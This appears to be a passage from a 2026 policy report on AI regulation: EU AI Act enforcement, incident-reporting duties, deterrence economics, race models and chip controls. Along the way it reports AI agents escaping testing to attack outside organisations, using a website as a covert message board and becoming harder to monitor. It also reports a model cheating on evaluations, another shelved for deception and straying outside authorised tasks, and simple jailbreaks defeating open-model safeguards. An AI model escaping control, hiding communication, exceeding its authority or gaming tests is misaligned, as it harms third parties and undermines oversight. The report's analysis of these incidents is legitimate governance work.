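A company's signature is weak evidence of what it does afterwards. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, which Uuk summarises, the signatories complained that the AI Act's most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

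Developers have sometimes published promised documents late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before publishing a safety report on it. A group of British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Google had described the first release as experimental, a label that a company can use to postpone its duty to report.

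California's SB 53 makes this kind of promise enforceable by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The best-known allegation of a breach concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misalignment at that level and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which it said this one lacked, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

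There appears to be no official finding against OpenAI, or any other company, under SB 53, so this remains an allegation. It also reveals a weakness in laws that enforce a company's own rules. The company writes the framework, runs the tests that determine whether a threshold applies, and interprets any unclear wording. METR's reviewers raised a related problem when they found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed an early-warning threshold. A developer that doesn't notice it has passed a threshold can follow its framework exactly and still not take the precautions it promised.

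### The AI Office's first four months

Since 2 August 2026, AI Office officials have been able to demand technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). Employees and users can report suspected violations through confidential channels. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, said that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is enough for a fine.

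These powers fill a gap, since the EU had asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. But the Office has few staff to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. The Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, or about one provider per evaluator.

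The AI Office sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later told the Act's scientific advisers that one topic of the requests was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

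OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. In November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

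Some outlets described the Commission's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic as an investigation, though the Commission did not. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

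The absence of fines is weak evidence that the law has failed, because four months is not long for a regulator to build a case against a large company. It is also too early to say that the law works. American authorities are at a similar stage. In October the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

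### Did OpenAI have to report its incidents?

OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face but sent no formal report about RubyGems, the software library that its agents reached in May. The Commission confirmed this to Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board.

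Article 55 required OpenAI to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Whether it broke this rule depends on whether the incidents were serious enough and on the unsettled question of how far the Act covers models still in testing.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. By October the Commission had narrowed its September claim. An official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model gets out, much as a virus might leave a laboratory, and affects the EU market. The attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU.

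Under this reading, two identical escapes would have different legal consequences if one hit a company with European customers and the other hit a company with none, even though the developer took the same risk both times.

Severity is the harder issue for Hugging Face. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably meets none of these. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also doubts that there was a duty to report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the case to argue for better rules on sharing information.

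Bastians and Herbosch, however, argue that the attack was reportable. Serious harm to property could plausibly include the compromise of a company's computer systems. The Commission's guidelines list cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though they are not binding. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, gives a company five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. A signatory would therefore find it hard to argue that such an attack was never meant to be reported, even if a court might read the Act itself more narrowly.

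In the RubyGems case, both the facts and the law are in dispute. Independent researchers say that OpenAI's agents targeted the library and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI says that the agents used it for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. There was probably nothing to report if OpenAI is right. The researchers' account would make the case for reporting stronger, but an attempted break-in that did no serious damage might still fall outside the definition. The Commission confirmed only that it had received no formal report, and Euractiv notes that the law is unclear on how serious an incident must be, so Soares goes too far in writing that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required.

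A company can over-report under these rules with little legal risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The harm to the company's reputation may be much greater, particularly if its competitors do not report their own incidents. The Act's scientific advisers told Virkkunen they were concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

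American state laws let developers leave even more unreported. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fischer and Presta find that no escape so far has clearly met the law's definition of such an incident. From 2027, New York and an Illinois law, SB 315, will set 72-hour deadlines using essentially the same definition, so these shorter deadlines won't apply to escapes that fall outside it either.

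Some companies therefore disclosed serious events late without clearly breaking any reporting law. When an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare statistics, the company waited a month to tell the government, and did so by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems, and disclosed it only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

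### Which failures the evidence shows

The known cases support some accusations better than others:

| Problem | Clearest case | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to assess | England's contact-tracing programme | Strong, because the government admitted it |
| Poor assessment | Snap's first assessment of My AI | Fairly strong, though the regulator's finding was provisional |
| Failure to report | RubyGems | Weak as proof of a breach, because both the facts and the duty are in dispute |
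| Lawful use of a loophole | Employers that treat a hiring tool as merely advisory | Strong that the law allows it, but nobody knows how many do it |

Loopholes probably explain more of the missing documents than open defiance does, but the comptroller found 17 potential breaches, so some employers that publish nothing may be breaking the law. Better enforcement would deal with those breaches, but it wouldn't affect employers that have correctly concluded that the law doesn't cover them.

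### When results changed a decision

It is hard to know how often an assessment stops a deployment, because systems that fail their tests and never launch usually leave no public record. Most published assessments therefore cover systems that were deployed, though a few cases are still informative.

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

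This is the clearest public example of a leading developer holding back a nearly finished model because of a poor safety result. No law is known to have forced the decision, and it came about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, when regulators and reporters were watching OpenAI closely. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case shows that a poor result can stop a model from launching on schedule, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a six-month delay while its competitors kept releasing models.

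OpenAI had made the opposite choice in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The update had done well in standard tests and a user trial. But the model flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company later said that it should have given the testers' doubts more weight, and that it would block future launches over such problems even when test and trial results were good. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise.

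Outside testers can influence a developer too. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally. Anthropic trained the model further and said it had largely fixed the problem in the version it released. The assessment changed the model itself and not just its release date, although the public has to rely mostly on Anthropic's account of the fix.

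Buyers sometimes have more power than regulators. SURF, which handles IT for Dutch universities, completed a data protection assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot in December 2024. It found four high risks and advised its members not to use the product for now. Microsoft made changes, and in 2025 SURF lowered its risk rating to medium. A single university would probably have had much less success.

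Amsterdam abandoned a model called Smart Check altogether after trying it on real cases. The city had built it to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. It consulted experts and welfare recipients, tested the model for bias and adjusted the training data to reduce it. In 2023 it ran the model on real applications for three months. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw*, the bias came back in a different form, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It also did no better than the caseworkers.

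Amsterdam's earlier tests had not predicted this result, so the city would have been wrong to rely on them alone. The pilot was useful because officials had not yet committed to the system and still had caseworkers to do the job. Snap, by contrast, had already released its chatbot when the regulator objected. These few cases suggest that an assessment has most influence when it comes before launch and the organisation has an alternative to the system.

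In all of these cases, the organisation could also expect blame if it deployed the system and it caused harm. The prospect of blame is a much weaker incentive when many deployers cause the harm together, as when their purchasing agents collectively squeeze a small supplier. No published case shows a company giving up a profitable agent to avoid that kind of harm.

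## Can penalties deter actors who intend to ignore the rules?

Penalties can deter a company that has money to lose and expects the authorities to catch it. They are much less effective against people who have never heard of the duty to assess risks, own very little, hide their identity or live where the regulator has no power. These people can now run capable agents, because anyone can download models that are only a few months behind the best commercial ones.

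### Five kinds of non-compliant actor

A non-compliant actor is anyone who deploys AI agents without meeting the legal duties that apply, or who operates where nobody can enforce them. The effect of a larger fine depends on why the actor ignores the rules:

| Actor | Example | Likely effect of a larger fine |
|---|---|---|
| Careless user | A shop owner gives a free agent the company's credit card and never looks up the rules | Small, unless the owner hears about it |
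| Calculating firm | A software company skips an assessment to launch three months earlier | Large, if the company expects the regulator to notice |
| Firm beyond the regulator's reach | A seller has no office or assets in the country where its agents trade | Small or none |
| Criminal | A fraudster's agents pose as hardware suppliers | Small, because fraud already carries a prison sentence |
| State | An intelligence service sends agents into foreign companies' systems | None in practice |

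Actors can move between these groups. A shop owner who ignores a warning letter is no longer merely careless, and a calculating firm may move its AI agents abroad. Some states break no rule, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Reid and colleagues leave rule-breakers out of scope. They explain how a deployer can protect itself from hostile counterparties, but not how a government could reduce their number. They also leave dealings between consumers' personal agents to later work.

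### What these actors can deploy

Careless users and calculating firms can use the best commercial models, but a provider that notices a problem can close their accounts. A criminal or a firm abroad can avoid that risk by using an open-weight model, which runs on the user's own computers or on rented ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common index as of 3 December. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a commercial model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, lagged by 177 days. These figures cover only public models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap also changes constantly, and was 64 days when Kimi's developer released the weights in November.

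Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones can.

The lag in hacking ability seems to be somewhat longer. Barry puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two studies used different models and tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, which makes them easier targets than a well-run company's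 network.

Criminals face fewer restrictions as well as lower prices. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer. But CAISI, the American government's testing body, also found that the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed help with building cyberattacks. However, CAISI thought GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking by outsiders better than other Chinese open models. As AISI points out, a developer can't withdraw a model or monitor its use once people have copies. A penalty imposed after the release would therefore not undo it.

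The software that turns a model into an agent is free too. OpenClaw's first code appeared in November 2025, and by mid-February it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Willison (2026). It can run code, carry out scheduled tasks and pass work between several agents (Foroudian, *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform*). Version 2.0, released at the end of August, made these features easier to use for people without technical skills. The installer looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and for models already on the computer, then sets up what it can automatically, according to *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

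A careless user can accidentally build a multi-agent system in an afternoon. The model may also violate the user's instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing firm Irregular caught GLM-5.3 doing this in some of its evaluations.

States are harder to assess because they can build their own models or use private ones from domestic companies, so the public figures are at best a lower limit for them.

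A lag of several months matters when defenders need time to repair their systems before attackers get a new capability. It matters much less for many of the interaction failures described earlier. For example, the agents that kept prices high in Fish and colleagues' experiment ran on GPT-4, which today's free models easily surpass.

### When breaking a rule pays

The standard economic model of deterrence comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974). He assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources in another way. In this model, offenders can have the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

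For a company that cares only about average profit, breaking a rule pays when

gain > chance of punishment × penalty

Suppose a company would earn an extra €2 million by launching an agent without the required assessment, and has a 5% chance of being punished. The fine must exceed €40 million (€2 million ÷ 0.05) to make the launch unprofitable on average. If the authorities also confiscate the €2 million when they catch the company, the fine only has to exceed €38 million.

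The 5% chance of a fine is the product of three probabilities. A regulator might notice a quarter of breaches, gather enough evidence in 40% of those cases, and impose a fine in half of the cases with enough evidence, which gives 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05. Interaction failures can make breaches considerably harder to notice and prove, because the harm may appear in one company's records while the cause is in another's.

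Under the EU's AI Act, the usual maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a €40 million fine is possible only if turnover exceeds about €1.3 billion. If a large company faced a maximum of €15 million and stood to gain about €2 million by breaking the rules, the chance of punishment would have to be above 13% to deter it. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million faces a maximum of €60,000, so it would still profit from any gain above that amount even if it were certain to be fined. The regulator could also order a company to withdraw the agent, which may cost more than the fine.

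Most companies stand to gain much less than €2 million from skipping an assessment. If a company would save only the cost of the assessment, which the European Commission estimates at up to €40,400, a fine of about €808,000 is enough to deter it at the same 5% chance of being fined. Companies have much more to gain when an assessment would delay a profitable launch or probably reveal that they shouldn't launch at all, which is also when the assessment matters most.

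In the simple formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the fine. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally think the chance matters more. There is good reason to expect this in companies, where a manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales may have left before a fine arrives. Delay also weakens deterrence. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a fine payable in four years would have to be about €59 million to deter as much as €40 million today. Regulators would therefore often do better to hire more investigators than to ask for higher maximum fines.

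Becker's model best fits a firm that weighs the expected penalty against the gain from breaking the rule. A careless user who doesn't know the rule doesn't weigh the penalty, so a short warning during installation might do more than a large fine. A firm beyond the regulator's reach has almost no chance of being punished, so no realistic fine would be large enough to deter it. A fraudster who already accepts the risk of prison is unlikely to worry about an extra fine for a missing assessment.

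### Fines larger than the offender can pay

Even a fine that is certain to be imposed has a limited effect on someone who can't pay it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

If the company has total assets of €5 million, including the €2 million gain from the launch, a 5% chance of losing everything costs it €250,000 on average, however high the official fine. The chance of punishment would have to exceed 40% to deter it. A company can also deliberately limit what it can lose by putting its agents in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing, unless the law lets the authorities pursue the parent.

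Companies with few assets also have less reason to take care. In Shavell's model, a company that must pay for any accident it causes takes no precautions if its assets are low enough, and takes more precautions as its assets grow. The incentive is stronger under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it failed to take proper care.

Consider a possible accident that would cost other people €1 million. A €30,000 test would reduce its chance from 10% to 2%, which is worth €80,000 in prevented harm. A company with assets of €350,000 would compare the cost of the test with its own expected payments:

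| Rule | Expected payment without the test | Expected payment with the test | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays for any accident | €35,000 | €7,000 | €28,000 |
| The company pays only if it skipped the test | €35,000 | €0 | €35,000 |

The company would skip the test under the first rule and carry it out under the second. A law could use this effect by making companies pay for harm if they skipped an assessment and excusing companies that assessed properly. Courts would then need to judge whether an assessment was proper, which is difficult when parts of the method are unsettled. A wealthy developer needs this incentive less, so Amodei's view that following the law should not shield AI companies from liability is more convincing for frontier developers than for small deployers.

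Insurance alone does not solve the problem. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought full cover against a $100,000 loss would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim, so many such people would not buy it. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) therefore examines making insurance or a minimum level of assets a condition of taking part, though this can also shut out some harmless small firms.

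Prison can deter people who have no money, but only if the authorities can identify and arrest them.

### Why a few non-compliant agents matter

Even if most deployers obey the rules, their agents can still encounter agents whose deployers don't. If 1% of agents are non-compliant and an agent meets 100 counterparties at random, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of meeting at least one non-compliant agent.

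| Non-compliant share | 10 counterparties | 100 counterparties | 1,000 counterparties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Penalties that removed nine out of ten non-compliant agents would move a deployer down one row of the table. For an agent with 1,000 counterparties, the average number of non-compliant agents it meets would fall from ten to one. If each meeting costs the deployer a few hundred euros, that is a 90% saving. But the agent would still have a 63% chance of meeting at least one, so its deployer could not safely drop its defences, and that chance is far too high if a single meeting could be catastrophic.

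The calculation assumes that meetings are random and that each one is equally likely to involve a non-compliant agent. Both assumptions are probably optimistic, because fraudsters look for vulnerable agents and one person can run many copies. For example, if ten of a marketplace's 10,000 deployers break the rules and run 1,000 agents each, while everyone else runs one, about half of all the agents are non-compliant.

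Not every non-compliant agent does harm. Some owners did not complete the required paperwork but still chose sensible settings. An agent can also fail despite a perfect assessment.

A marketplace can punish bad behaviour by excluding the offender, but this deters very little if the offender can return under a new name. In Becker's terms, the penalty for cheating is then little more than the effort or money needed to open a new account. Reid and colleagues warn that reputation systems for agents need to resist easily created identities, and that language models give praise too much weight when they summarise others' reports about an agent. They found no reputation system in use that dealt with both problems.

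### Do rules bind only the careful?

Critics of regulation often argue that rules stop the wrong people. Applied to a duty to assess, the argument runs as follows:

1. The duty costs money and time for everyone who obeys it.
2. Those who obey it are mostly people who would have been careful anyway.
3. The people most likely to cause harm will ignore it, and penalties will not stop them.
4. When careful deployers slow down, reckless ones take over more of the field.
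5. The duty therefore makes the public less safe.

Premise 1 is true. Premise 2 is too strong, since some companies become more careful under pressure. Snap, for example, assessed its chatbot thoroughly only after a regulator objected to its first assessment.

Premise 3 depends on who causes most of the harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and Anthropic and Google disclosed attacks by their own models. These are large companies with known addresses and plenty to lose. Knight Capital's trading losses also came from an ordinary firm that was already regulated. But this evidence is lopsided, because large companies are more likely than criminals to discover and disclose incidents. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much harm each type of actor causes.

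The effect of a duty on total harm depends on how much of that harm comes from deployers who respond to penalties. Suppose they cause 70% of it, and the duty reduces the harm they cause by a fifth. That alone would cut total harm by 14%, so the duty would make things worse only if harm from everyone else rose by more than 14 ÷ 30, or about 47%. If they cause only 20% of the harm, the same duty would cut the total by 4%, and a 5% rise in harm from everyone else would cancel the benefit.

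Such a rise is plausible only where the two groups compete. An overseas seller with an untested pricing agent may win customers from a shop that spends a month on tests. A fraudster does not gain market share when an honest company delays its launch, so premise 4 hardly applies to crime. Better assessments might even reduce criminals' income. If testing cut the purchasing company's failure rate against hostile sellers from 8% to 0.8%, a fraudster would need ten times as many attempts to earn the same amount.

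Premise 4 is more troubling for the most capable models. If a duty delayed every commercial release by 60 days and open-weight developers carried on as before, Raschka's 93-day gap would shrink to about a month. Defenders would have less time with the best models before attackers got something similar. But a developer can give defenders early access while holding back general release. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

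A duty to assess can also make offenders easier to punish. A regulator can ask for the assessment and penalise a company that has none, whereas without the duty it generally has to wait for harm, trace it to a particular agent and show that the company was at fault. If this raised the chance of punishment from 5% to 30%, the fine needed to offset a €2 million gain would fall from €40 million to about €6.7 million.

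Penalizing a missing assessment works only if the regulator knows who was required to have one. Under New York's hiring law, for example, a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Such penalties also do little about an anonymous agent run from abroad, though a company could refuse to deal with an agent that has no assessment on record.

The argument therefore counts against an expensive duty that applies only to domestic firms in a market where foreign competitors can easily replace them, but it doesn't justify leaving out the duty altogether.

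### When unsafe competitors win a race

Race models are a more formal way to examine premise 4. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams that compete to dominate a market with AI. At each development step, a team either follows safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skips them and works faster. Each step earns a little income, and the first team to finish all the steps wins a large prize. Teams that skip precautions risk a disaster that wipes out their gains.

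As in other models from evolutionary game theory, the teams tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something else at random, rather than calculating the best strategy in advance. Some always play safe, some never do, and others start safely and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous step.

In one of the paper's examples of a short race, the prize is 10,000, a safe team needs 100 steps, and an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast. Leaving aside the small income and safety cost at each step, a team's average payoff per step is roughly:

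| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe team against a safe one | Safe team against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

Two safe teams share the prize, and each gets 50 per step. Two unsafe teams finish in two-thirds as much time, so each would get 75 per step if nothing went wrong. With a 60% chance of disaster, each unsafe team's expected payoff falls to 30 per step.

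At 60%, all the teams would do better if everyone were safe, but a team that skips precautions beats a safe rival, so others copy it. Sanctions can help here. At 90%, pairs of safe teams earn so much more than anyone else that safety spreads without sanctions. At 20%, two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones. Forcing everyone to be safe would then reduce each team's earnings by 10 per step, which Han and colleagues regard as over-regulation.

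Under the same payoffs, if *s* is the speed of an unsafe team relative to a safe one, the teams are better off all acting safely when the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. Copying leads them to act safely only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). Sanctions are useful only between these two limits, which are 33% and 78% when *s* = 1.5.

The model also includes a chance that someone discovers an unsafe team, which then loses its income for that step. In a short race, even a 50% chance of discovery at every step does not move the boundaries, because one step's income is tiny compared with the prize. This agrees with Becker's model, in which frequent punishment achieves little if the penalty is small relative to the gain. In a long race, the income from each step matters more than the distant prize, so discovery is a stronger deterrent.

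Regulators would find these results hard to apply because they rarely know the risk in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore tests another rule. Two teams can agree to be safe before a race. If one breaks the agreement, either the other team or an outside institution punishes it. A team that never agreed can take risks without punishment.

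A reckless team can have a reason to commit, because in the main version of the model, teams that are willing to commit take precautions only when their rival commits too. In the 60% example, a team that refuses meets an unsafe rival and gets 30 instead of the 60 it could have taken from a safe one. Two teams that keep an agreement get 50 each, minus any cost of making it. The researchers found similar levels of safety when the willing teams took precautions whether or not their rival committed.

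*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing all unsafe behaviour reduced it in the dilemma zone but also suppressed useful risk-taking where disasters were unlikely. Punishing only broken commitments avoided most of that suppression. A duty to assess could also help by giving the regulator some of the information about risk that it lacks in the model.

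These results are theoretical, and their assumptions fit some actors much better than others. Every team is assumed to want the prize, notice who is succeeding and be vulnerable to sanctions. That describes calculating firms in one market reasonably well, but none of the teams represents a fraudster who profits from harming others, a state with military aims or a company that sanctions can't reach.

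The model also counts only the teams' own payoffs as social welfare, so it leaves out harm to outsiders. High prices harm customers, for example, and OpenAI's agents attacked a company that had no part in the test. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that many of the worst risks from advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users, which would make this omission less serious. But if outsiders bear most of the damage, the model can treat a race as useful innovation when it leaves society worse off. Sanctions would then be justified at lower levels of risk than the formulas imply.

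*Trust or Check?* (2026) presents a later model that adds users who can check what developers do, though checking takes effort. The population tends towards one of three outcomes: developers offer unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that people adopt widely, or safe systems that people adopt widely. Neither regulation alone nor blind trust is enough to prevent the first two. The paper supports combining meaningful sanctions with monitoring that takes little effort. Such monitoring is difficult to provide when a user's agent meets hundreds of unfamiliar agents a day.

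## What else can prevent or limit dangerous deployments?

A deployer who ignores the law still needs computing power, a model, somewhere to run it and usually a way to get paid. The businesses that supply these things can act as gatekeepers by refusing customers, and a regulator can often reach them when it can't reach the deployer. The closest precedent is the American effort against robocalls (automated phone calls), which has cut off more than a thousand phone companies but has reduced the number of calls only slightly. Potential victims can also protect themselves without the deployer's help.

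### Chips and cloud computing

Advanced chips are easier to control than software because very few companies can make them. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. The US export control agency issued a rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

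Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains the details. The rule covers data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It works roughly like this:

1. The chip seller finds out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them.
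2. It adds up the computing power those customers will get, including from linked data centres that operate as one.
3. If the total exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", the seller needs a licence before it ships.
4. If the data centre takes on such customers later, whoever holds the chips may need a licence then.

An Nvidia H200 chip scores about 15,800 on this scale, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. The seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the use, but American export law counts awareness that the use is highly probable as knowledge, so deliberately not asking is risky. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence, so there is no evidence yet of the rule's effect.

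Another rule, from January 2026, made customer checks a condition of selling some chips to China itself. It replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200, according to Baker McKenzie. Exporters also had to list certain remote users and verify restrictions on access and on transfers of model weights, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

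These rules can slow the training of new models much more than the use of existing ones. It would take 760 H200s, running at 40% of their top speed, more than a year to perform 10²⁵ calculations, the amount of training computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk. But a fraudster can run many large open-weight models on a single server with eight H200s, about 1% of the 760-chip threshold. The rule also doesn't apply if the fraudster's company is in certain countries, such as Portugal.

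Customer checks by cloud companies could reach some of these smaller users. The company would verify who is renting its servers, investigate complaints and close accounts used for attacks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, but does not appear to have finalized them. Criminals can get around the checks with stolen identities or their own hardware. A cloud company also can't easily tell a fraudulent purchasing agent from an honest one without reading its customers' data.

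### Before the weights are released

A developer can withdraw a commercial model but not an open-weight one, so the best time to assess an open-weight model is before release. For the assessment to be useful, the developer has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. The developer therefore retrains the model to be as dangerous as possible, gives it good tools, tests it, and compares the results with those of models people can already download.

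Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to do as well as it could at biology and hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model, but was slightly ahead of other open models in biology. OpenAI decided that this advantage was small enough to release the weights.

Comparing a new model only with those already available can let risk accumulate, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If every new model is 5% riskier than the last, ten releases raise the risk by 63%, though no single developer added much. For agents, the comparison should also include many copies working together, since anyone who downloads the weights can run as many as their hardware allows.

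Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues did this with material related to biological weapons. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, but it could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering is less promising against hacking, which depends on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

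Few governments can require any of this, but the EU's Article 55 duties cover open-weight models with systemic risk. In the United States, the November chip rule formally abolished an export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes. That category never covered published weights, and the government had already said it would not enforce it.

Assessment before release is one of the few measures that can affect criminals and foreign firms as much as anyone else, but it fails once any developer releases a comparable model. The best open-weight model in December 2026 was Chinese, so an American requirement to assess models before release would not have stopped people from downloading it.

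### How phone companies sign and refuse calls

Someone who makes robocalls has much in common with someone who runs a hostile agent. Both can act cheaply, from abroad and under a false identity. Since 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American phone regulator, has required large phone companies to authenticate calls with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), which proposes stricter rules, describes how it works:

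1. The caller's phone company attaches a digitally signed record with its own name, the caller's number and a grade. An A means that the company knows the customer and the customer may use that number. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C that it can vouch for neither.
2. The record travels with the call through any companies in between.
3. The receiving company uses a public key to check the record. It can take the grade into account when it decides whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

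A phone company needs a certificate to sign calls and has to renew it periodically. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, can revoke the token that a company needs to get a certificate.

A separate register, the Robocall Mitigation Database, gives phone companies the power to refuse calls. Every phone company must file its plan for preventing illegal calls there, and other companies may accept calls only from companies listed in it. In September 2026 the FCC (2026) removed 14 companies that had not corrected their filings, and gave the rest of the industry two days to start blocking their calls. Investigators can also trace a suspicious call by asking each company in the chain who passed it on.

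None of this requires the caller's cooperation. If the caller's phone company is dishonest too, the next one can refuse its traffic.

### What the figures show about the calls that continue

The FCC has made large-scale use of its power to refuse. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay on the register. By the end of August 2025 it had removed 185 of the companies and then more than 1,200 others, according to the FCC (2025).

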